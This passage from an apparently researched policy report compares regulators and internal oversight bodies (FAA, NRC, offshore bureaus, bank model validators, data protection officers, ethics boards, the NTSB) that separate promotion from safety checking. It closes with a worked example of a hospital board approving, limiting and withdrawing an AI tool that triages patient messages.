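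The bureau also remained exposed to politics. The Interior Department issued a strict rule on controlling wells in April 2016, relaxed it in May 2019 under a president who wanted more drilling, and strengthened parts of it in 2023 under the next president. The bureau did not sell leases during this period, but its director had no fixed term and the Interior Secretary set its priorities.

### Changing the words of the aviation mandate

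Congress changed the legal duties of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) without dividing the agency, though the FAA is often cited as having lost its promotional role. The 1958 law that created the FAA required it to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. On 11 May 1996 ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in Florida after a fire in its cargo hold, killing all 110 people on board. Critics accused the FAA of protecting ValuJet, a fast-growing low-cost airline.

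A law of 9 October 1996, in a section headed "Elimination of dual mandate", made safety the FAA's highest priority and removed some of the language about promotion. The agency kept the same staff, managers and offices. The lawmakers who settled the final text explained that they intended only to address a public perception of conflict, not to change the agency's organisation or functions. The FAA must still "encourage the development of civil aeronautics", and its commercial space office must both promote and license private launches.

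The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to a joint safety programme of the government and the industry. Airlines and regulators in the programme studied accident data together and agreed on remedies, such as better warnings when a plane flies too close to the ground. Nothing suggests that the new wording of 1996 caused the fall, and close cooperation with the industry seems to have helped.

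The FAA's closeness to airlines also caused trouble. In 2008 congressional investigators revealed that an FAA supervisor had let Southwest Airlines keep flying planes that had missed mandatory inspections for cracks. At the time, the agency was running a "customer service initiative" that treated airlines as its customers.

The Boeing 737 MAX was a far more serious test. Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor, and did not mention it in the pilots' manual. A Lion Air MAX crashed on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over some 45 years, or about one every three years, if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA warned pilots but let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded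 them only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

Boeing employees did much of the FAA's certification work. The company had authorised them to act for the agency, and they approved many parts of the design. About 1,500 people worked in this programme, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw it. A congressional investigation concluded in September 2020 that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected. Congress had itself encouraged the agency to delegate more, most recently in a law that took effect weeks before the first crash.

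Removing promotion from the FAA's mandate in 1996 did not prevent this, but the case is weak evidence about full splits, since the FAA never had one. It does show that an agency can favour an industry even when the law tells it to put safety first, if it depends on the industry's staff and Congress wants faster approvals. In December 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over the industry employees who act on its behalf, which addressed that dependence more directly than the 1996 change had.

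### The United States moves back

#### One offshore bureau again

On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order that merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration. Revenue collection stays separate. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* justifies the merger on the grounds that the two bureaus had duplicate executives, computer systems and support staff, often in the same cities, and that one bureau could move its people to where they were needed. The department also argues that the disaster's root causes lay mainly in companies' operations and not in how the old agency was organised.

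The commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill also blamed government oversight, and it recommended a safety agency whose head would serve a fixed term. The Interior Department never created such an agency, so the arrangement it has now abandoned was weaker than the one the commission proposed.

The order keeps the safety rules adopted since 2010 but links the merger to the administration's "energy dominance" policy. Three Democratic members of Congress asked for an audit, warning that the merger might collapse the "firewall" between development and safety. They also questioned a proposal to cut the two bureaus' combined staff by 20%, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office. Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that people who had investigated the regulators after the spill had also warned of trouble.

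The department reports more than 12,000 offshore inspections a year, or roughly nine for each of its nearly 1,300 structures. These figures measure inspectors' workload but not whether inspections prevent accidents, and the order contains no accident or spill rates to support either the split or the merger. The new director has until April 2027 to settle the bureau's structure and until July 2027 to report on inspections, so the merger has no results yet.

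#### The NRC's new mission

The NRC remains separate from the Department of Energy, but Congress and the president have changed what they want from it. President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act on 9 July 2024. According to an NRC staff paper, it directed the agency to regulate efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. On 24 January 2025 the NRC adopted a mission of protecting the public by "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology (NRC, 2025). Its old mission was to provide reasonable assurance of adequate protection (World Nuclear News, *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*).

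The Act does not give the NRC a duty to promote nuclear power, since a regulator can avoid unnecessary limits and still refuse an unsafe design. President Trump went further in Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025. He criticised the NRC for not "efficiently promoting" nuclear energy, told it to make facilitating nuclear power part of its mission, and ordered it to weigh the economic and security benefits of reactors alongside safety.

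Supporters see this as a correction. The order points out that other energy sources also carry risks, such as pollution, and a regulator that ignores them may refuse a reactor and leave people breathing smoke from a coal plant. The NRC could weigh a reactor's benefits without promoting nuclear power, as the Food and Drug Administration weighs a drug's benefits without marketing it.

But the order also requires the NRC to decide on a new reactor within 18 months, and the agency can extend the deadline only if the applicant is at fault. Caps on the total hourly fees it can charge an applicant will enforce the deadline. If reviewers reached the cap and needed another 2,000 hours to settle a doubt about a cooling system, the agency would lose $296,000 in fees at the reduced rate of $148 an hour for advanced reactors. The sum is small for the NRC, but the cap would still give it a financial reason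 to approve a reactor quickly rather than investigate further. Drug approvals just before the Food and Drug Administration's target dates raised a similar concern, although its staff disputed the evidence.

| Date | Change at the NRC |
|---|---|
| 30 March 2026 | Final rule creates a new licensing route for advanced reactors, which Congress requested in 2019 |
| 22 October 2026 | Applicants may use data from reactors that the energy and war departments tested |
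| 30 October 2026 | Contested hearings get fixed schedules, from about six months to a year in most cases |
| 12 November 2026 | Independent advisers concentrate on new designs and significant safety issues |

The October rule on test data was the first major change to reactor regulations that the agency completed under the president's order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). It came 17 months after the president signed the order, which had allowed 18 months for the whole revision. In Murphy's *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says he expects the work to continue well into 2027.

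The rule reconnects the regulator with the body that took over promotion in 1974. The Department of Energy develops and promotes reactors, and evidence from its demonstrations can now support a commercial licence. Under the executive order, the NRC was to leave alone any risk that the other departments had already addressed. The final rule is more cautious because applicants must still meet the NRC's own requirements and identify differences in design, site or hazards.

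Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that hearings will start while staff are still reviewing an application, instead of afterwards. This should save months without lowering the safety standard, but it could make opponents argue their case before seeing the staff's full findings.

The change to the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards may matter more. The old Atomic Energy Commission overrode the committee's doubts about the Detroit Edison reactor in 1956, and in 1976 the committee asked for more accident studies at Three Mile Island. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman in support of the new rule. Longstreth and colleagues also favour it, because interviews with regulators and committee members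 suggested that reviews of familiar designs were slow and seldom useful. But Three Mile Island was a familiar design, and whether the committee can still raise concerns like the one it raised there depends on how broadly the NRC interprets "safety-significant".

Licensing has become faster. In May 2024 the NRC accepted TerraPower's application for a new kind of reactor in Wyoming, and it finished its safety review in December 2025, about a year and a half later. The review began before the executive order, so the earlier reforms and the applicant's preparation deserve some of the credit. Nieh told Reuters that the agency was getting closer to its 18-month target and would take longer if safety required it.

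Speed is easy to measure, but the effect on safety will take years to appear. The agency's independence is also disputed. The president dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in 2025, and the NRC must now send its rule changes to the White House for approval. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research group, concluded in September 2026 that the orders had compromised the agency's political independence. Nieh rejected this and said that the NRC still makes its own regulatory decisions within the administration's general policies.

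Frequent reform could slow licensing. Longstreth and colleagues warn that too much restructuring reduces efficiency, because staff and applicants have to learn new rules while reactors are under review. Researchers at Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy say that rules that change with each administration will deter investors, since nuclear projects last for decades. If a serious accident followed a rushed review, the industry could lose the public support that made the reforms possible.

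### How well each case supports splitting

The ranking below combines how far the regulator's behaviour changed with how confidently anyone can link the change to the split.

| Rank | Case | Best evidence for the split | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Japan, 2012 | A ban on TEPCO's largest plant and a refused restart | New standards and public anger arrived at the same time |
| 2 | Britain, 1991 | No disaster like Piper Alpha since, and far fewer deaths in European than in US waters | Safety cases arrived almost together with the split |
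| 3 | Norway, 2004 | Fewer leaks, without a recent disaster behind the reform | The industry's own campaign, and an earlier separation within the agency |
| 4 | US nuclear power, 1975 | Final say on safety, then much tougher enforcement | Little improvement until Three Mile Island |
| 5 | US offshore oil, 2010–11 | A bureau devoted to safety | Old weaknesses persisted, and politics changed its rules |
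| 6 | US aviation, 1996 | A legal priority for safety | Congress did not split the agency, and the MAX crashes followed |

Japan comes first because its new regulator made costly decisions against powerful companies, and its predecessor's conflict of interest is unusually well documented. The order of Britain and Norway is less certain. Norway gives the cleaner comparison, and someone who cared most about ruling out the effects of a disaster could put it first, but the change it made was small.

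American nuclear power is the hardest case for supporters of splitting promotion from safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had spent four years without a duty to promote nuclear power, and its inspectors were still checking paperwork when the Three Mile Island reactor partly melted in 1979. Supporters can reply that the split allowed the NRC to become tougher later. That would explain why it was still issuing far more fines in 1987 than before the accident, under a president who favoured nuclear power. But the accident itself could explain the NRC's record equally well.

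## Separation inside one organisation: what has worked

A hospital or university cannot create its own regulator, because everyone it employs ultimately answers to the same chief executive or president. The most it can do is separate promotion from policing internally, perhaps with some independent review from outside. Banks, research institutions and hospitals have long used such arrangements in other fields. Regulators or researchers have examined what happens in several of them when a powerful colleague wants the checker's approval.

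### Bank staff who check other people's models

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much money they could lose. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on how banks should guard against faulty models. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, widely known as SR 11-7, is built around "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who can get a model changed.

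Under SR 11-7, the people who validate a model should generally be people who did not build it, do not use it and have no stake in whether it passes. They need enough technical skill to challenge the builders, and explicit authority to take a problem to a manager senior enough to fix it. If they find serious faults, the bank should keep the model out of use or restrict it tightly until the faults are corrected. It should reject a model that cannot be fixed. The bank should keep checking models after launch and review each one at least once a year.

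The regulators wanted banks to judge independence by "actions and outcomes", and did not insist on a separate department. Developers could do some of the testing if an independent person reviewed it critically. The regulators saw a record of cases in which validation had changed a model or its use as one sign of real influence. A hospital AI board could keep a similar record.

SR 11-7 also partly answers the argument that a system's users are the best people to check it. The regulators valued users' feedback but warned that users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A loan officer whose bonus depends on lending would soon complain about a model that rejected good borrowers, but might not mention that it also accepted bad ones.

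#### JPMorgan's new risk model

Less than a year after SR 11-7 appeared, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office was making very large trades in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The bank had set limits on the office's "value at risk", an estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day. The office broke those limits in early 2012.

According to the OCC's *Consent Order* (2013), the bank then introduced a new model that gave a much lower estimate of risk, and it left the old limits in place. If a model halves the estimate, traders can double their positions without breaching the limit. The unit kept adding risk, and its losses eventually exceeded $6 billion.

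JPMorgan employed people to check its models. Its own investigation found that an internal group had reviewed a new model that ran on error-prone spreadsheets. It also found that some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the trading unit. According to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, which summarises a Senate investigation, the analyst who wrote the model worked for the traders and had never built one of its kind, which the bank's policy allowed.

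The OCC ordered the bank to plan a stricter system. Reviewers would need explicit authority to challenge developers and could not rely too heavily on what developers told them. The bank could use a rejected model only with a senior official's written authorisation, given through a documented process for exceptions.

The economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli compared American bank holding companies, scoring the strength and independence of their risk management by measures such as the chief risk officer's rank and pay. Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Cautious companies may have been more likely to appoint powerful risk officers, so the study does not prove that the officers caused the difference.

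#### The 2026 replacement

American regulators withdrew SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk, on 17 April 2026. Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The new guidance retains the principle of effective challenge by people with enough independence and standing. But under it, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk staff, and banks may use a model before validating it when the business need is urgent.

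JPMorgan's case partly supports this change of emphasis, since the bank had a review group that did not stop the model. But the bank's risk managers also complained that they had too little independence, and a reviewer who fears the trading desk is unlikely to review its models rigorously.

The replacement leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which can act without a person directing each step. In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for these systems, which it calls "super intelligence", following a presidential order. Under this framework, uses with more serious consequences "may warrant" more independent validation, but Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that it sets no enforceable requirements. A bank's AI agent that approves loans therefore faces vaguer expectations of independent checking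 than an ordinary credit-scoring model did under SR 11-7.

*Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (Bank for International Settlements, 2025) similarly recommends that central banks adapt banking's "three lines of defence" (front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors) to their own use of AI.

### Data protection officers

European privacy law has the clearest rule on which jobs one person may combine. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, public bodies and many companies must appoint a data protection officer, who advises on the law and monitors whether the organisation follows it. The officer may be an employee with other duties, as long as those duties do not create a conflict of interest. The officer reports to the highest level of management and takes no instructions on how to do the job. The organisation must provide the necessary resources and cannot dismiss or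 penalise the officer for doing the work.

The EU's Court of Justice explained the conflict-of-interest rule for data protection officers in a case about X-FAB Dresden, a German chipmaker. The company's data protection officer also chaired its works council, which represents employees. In December 2017 the company dismissed him from the first role at the request of the regional privacy authority, and he sued. The Court ruled on 9 February 2023 that a conflict may exist if the officer's other duties involve deciding the purposes and means of processing personal data. National courts must decide case by case, considering the organisation's structure and internal policies. Four months later Germany's Federal Labour Court held that the two posts were incompatible, because a works council decides which employee data it needs and how to use them.

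The test concerns what the officer decides, so nobody has to prove that they behaved badly. Adapting it to AI would be easy, with a rule that bars anyone who decides what a tool is for, or which tool to buy, from leading its review. A chief information officer who selects a hospital's software would fail this test, as would many American chief AI officers.

Data protection authorities have fined companies for breaking the rule. In 2022 the Berlin authority announced a fine of €525,000 against a company in an online retail group, whose data protection officer also managed two firms that processed data for the company. In 2020 the Belgian authority fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit. The Belgian case shows that two oversight jobs can conflict, because the officer would have had to check data processing that those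 departments had arranged.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, reported in January 2024 on a survey of data protection officers and their employers that received more than 17,000 responses. Most officers said they had the necessary skills and received no instructions about their work, but some lacked resources or had conflicting duties. The survey may understate the pressure on officers because it relied on their own answers and those of their employers.

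The law protects officers' jobs, but the main weakness of the arrangement is that they can only advise. If a hospital's officer objects to an AI tool, the managers may still use it, although European regulators recommend that they record their reasons.

### Research ethics boards

American research institutions give their ethics boards much more power. Federal rules require a board to have at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest may answer questions about a study but cannot help review it.

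An institution's officials may stop a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has refused. A researcher whose study is refused can only revise it or persuade the board. This is a stronger safeguard than the JPMorgan order, which allows written exceptions. The board can also suspend a study already under way.

The institution still appoints the members of its research ethics board, most of whom are its own employees and may be colleagues of the researchers. The psychiatrist Robert Klitzman interviewed 46 people who chaired, ran or served on such boards, and many described conflicts that came from working for the institution whose research they judged. Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed board members at medical schools and research hospitals in 2005 and 2014. The share who had felt pressure from their institution or department to approve a study fell from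 about 19% to 10%. About a third of members had ties to industry in both surveys, but members with a conflict had become more likely to disclose it.

That is encouraging, though members may also have become more careful about what they admit in surveys. Stronger evidence comes from a direct test, in which investigators from the Government Accountability Office invented a company and a surgical gel and sent a study of the gel to three commercial ethics boards. Two refused it, and one of them called it "junk". The third, Coast, approved it. Congressional investigators reported in 2009 that Coast had approved all 356 proposals it had reviewed over five years. Coast was a separate company, but its income came from the sponsors and researchers whose studies it judged. A hospital that pays an outside firm to certify its AI should ask how often the firm refuses certification, and whether it would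 lose the business by refusing.

Ethics boards also answer to a regulator. In July 2001 federal officials suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins University after a healthy volunteer, Ellen Roche, died in an asthma study. The officials found that the university's boards had not discussed most new proposals individually at their meetings. No federal office can suspend all of a hospital's AI tools if its AI board is careless.

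The evidence on outcomes is poor even for ethics boards. A 2011 review by Lura Abbott and Christine Grady covered 43 studies and found that boards often reached different decisions about similar research. It found little evidence on whether boards protect research participants.

### Hospital drug committees

Hospital AI boards are more like drug committees than ethics boards. A pharmacy and therapeutics committee, usually made up of doctors, pharmacists and nurses, decides which medicines the hospital will stock. It has to approve useful drugs and reject poor or overpriced ones, and the companies selling them have a strong incentive to win over its members.

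Mary-Margaret Chren and Seth Landefeld studied doctors at a teaching hospital in Cleveland who had asked its committee to add a drug. The odds that a doctor had requested a particular company's drug were about 13 times as high if the doctor had met that company's sales representatives. Some doctors may have met the representatives because they already wanted the drug, but the result still suggests that commercial influence can reach a committee through its applicants even when its members have no commercial ties.

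The usual remedy is for members to declare their interests and leave before the vote. Researchers have seldom compared hospital committees with and without this rule, but there are better studies of similar arrangements. Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined 15 years of votes by the Food and Drug Administration's outside advisers. Advisers typically had about a 52% chance of voting for a drug, compared with 63% for those with financial ties only to its maker. Advisers with ties to both the maker and its competitors showed no such bias.

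Ian Larkin and colleagues (2017) studied 19 academic medical centres that restricted visits and gifts from drug company representatives. Before the restrictions, the drugs that representatives promoted made up about 19% of prescriptions in their classes, and the policies reduced this by 1.7 percentage points compared with similar doctors elsewhere. The change was significant at eight of the 11 centres that limited both gifts and visits and had a way to enforce the rules, but at only one of the other eight.

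Conflict-of-interest rules often lack enforcement. In 2013 the US health department's inspector general found that many committees choosing drugs for Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, let members decide for themselves whether they had a conflict. An AI board should give that decision to someone else, because a vendor's influence can be hard to see. A radiologist may own no shares in a vendor but depend on it for research funding or early access to its software.

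### Investigators who cannot give orders

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American aviation accidents and serious accidents in other forms of transport. It does not certify aircraft, license airlines or impose fines, so it never has to defend its own approval of a plane that crashed. Congress moved it out of the Department of Transportation in 1975 because its investigations often had to examine the department's conduct.

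The NTSB's main tool is the published recommendation. When it addresses one to the Transportation Secretary, the Secretary must reply within 90 days, and the public can see whether anyone acted. By the NTSB's own count, recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. Companies and agencies would probably have made some of these changes anyway.

The NTSB's power to recommend has limits. After a fire in the cargo hold of an American Airlines jet in 1988, it urged the Federal Aviation Administration to require smoke detectors and fire extinguishing systems in holds of that type. The agency declined, judging the cost too high. In 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire in a hold that had neither and crashed, which led Congress to change the agency's mandate. The agency issued the requirement in 1998. The NTSB could not prevent the crash, but its earlier recommendation had put the danger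 on record.

The NTSB is not completely insulated from industry or politics. Engineers from manufacturers and airlines help it gather facts, although its own staff write the conclusions. In a 2000 study, the research organisation RAND warned that relying on these engineers could create conflicts of interest. Board members have five-year terms, but President Trump dismissed the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before Brown's term ended.

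Two hospitals could copy the arrangement cheaply by agreeing to investigate each other's serious AI failures, with access to records and staff but no power to order changes. Outside investigators would have less to lose from an embarrassing finding than the hospital's own staff would, as long as the two hospitals did not go easy on each other in the hope of similar treatment.

### Which features have evidence behind them

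Several features recur in the arrangements that have given overseers some real independence, but the support for them is uneven.

| Feature | Where it appears | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced conflict-of-interest rules | Medical centres' limits on drug sales representatives | Good comparative evidence, though about prescribing |
| Separate reporting line | Bank model checkers, data protection officers | Some evidence from banks, but cautious banks may choose it |
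| Veto that only a more senior person can override, in writing | The JPMorgan order; ethics boards have a stronger form | Mostly professional opinion |
| Protected budget and tenure | Data protection officers, NTSB members | Mostly professional opinion |
| Published decisions | NTSB recommendations | Some indirect evidence |

The case for a written override is that it makes one named person responsible. An executive can pressure a reviewer in private without consequence, but a signed statement accepting a known fault will still exist after an accident. Nobody seems to have measured how often this changes an executive's mind. The signer's rank also matters. An American chief AI officer's waiver is in writing but needs no approval from anyone more senior.

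After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, accident investigators recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority with sole power to grant waivers from technical requirements. They wanted headquarters to fund it directly, so that it would have no responsibility for the shuttle's schedule or costs. Their argument for protected funding is persuasive, but it rests on an inquiry into one disaster, not a comparison of organisations.

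Most of the evidence for publication comes from publishing performance figures. In Wisconsin, Judith Hibbard and colleagues found that hospitals whose quality scores became public did more to improve than hospitals that received their scores privately or not at all. An AI board's list of refusals is a different kind of information, and publishing it could lead the board to refuse more tools just to look strict.

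These studies rarely account for the drawbacks of separation, such as weaker coordination and reviewers who know too little about daily work. To limit the second problem, SR 11-7 called for validators to know the business that used the model.

### One AI tool from proposal to withdrawal

Suppose a hospital's digital director wants to buy software that sorts patients' online messages into urgent and routine, so that nurses can answer the urgent ones first. The software costs $300,000 a year. The director also chairs the hospital's AI board.

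The hospital would apply the X-FAB test to the board before the proposal arrives. The director decides what the software is for and which product to buy, so the director could present the proposal and answer questions but could not chair the review or vote. A senior nurse from the patient safety team would take the chair, and the board would gain two members from outside the hospital, one of them a patient. The compliance office, not the members themselves, would decide whose ties to the vendor disqualify them.

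A reviewer then tests the software and reports to the quality committee of the hospital's trustees. Only that committee can remove the reviewer or cut the testing budget. The hospital sets aside 10% of the software's price, or $30,000 a year, for checks. A smaller hospital might share a reviewer with nearby hospitals.

The reviewer runs the software on 2,000 old messages, 100 of which nurses had judged urgent. The software finds 92 of the urgent messages, but it misses six of the 20 that are not in English, compared with two of the 80 in English. Nurses who handle these messages help the reviewer understand the errors, which preserves some of the benefit of involving users.

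The board approves the software only for messages in English, and nurses still read the rest themselves. The condition is binding because the purchasing office will not sign a contract without the board's written approval. A university's purchasing office could apply the same check, although a campus would need the university system's agreement to apply it to systemwide contracts.

The digital director objects because the hospital has promised patients a service in every language. Only the chief executive can override the board, and must do so in a signed statement acknowledging that the software missed six of 20 urgent messages in other languages. The statement goes to the trustees, and the override expires after 90 days. The hospital could instead allow no override, as with the ethics boards. That would better protect patients from an impatient executive, but an over-cautious board could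 block a useful tool indefinitely. An override that expires seems the better compromise here, because nurses can read the messages themselves if the software isn't used.

Once in use, the software sorts 8,000 messages in English a month, of which 160 are urgent. At the error rate in the test, it would label four of those as routine. A nurse who reread a random 200 of the roughly 7,500 messages labelled routine would find none of the four about nine times out of ten. The reviewer therefore looks instead at patients who went to the emergency department within two days of sending a message labelled routine. There may be only 40 of them, and they are more likely than a random sample to include the patients whose urgent messages the software mislabelled.

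Before launch, when nobody yet depends on the software, the board sets the threshold for withdrawing it. If the reviewer finds more than ten missed urgent messages in a month, the reviewer can switch it off that day without calling a meeting. At the expected error rate, fewer than one month in 300 would be that bad by chance. The contract lets the hospital leave without paying for the remaining years, so the digital director has less reason to ask for another six months.

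In the second year the vendor updates the software, and the reviewer finds 14 missed messages in one month. The reviewer switches the software off, and nurses go back to reading every message. One of the 14 patients had a serious infection, so a team from another hospital investigates, and the chief executive has 90 days to respond publicly to its recommendations. The board can vote to restart the software after new tests, but the digital director cannot. The hospital publishes an annual list of its AI decisions, with patients' details removed, that includes the original condition, the withdrawal and the reasons for both.
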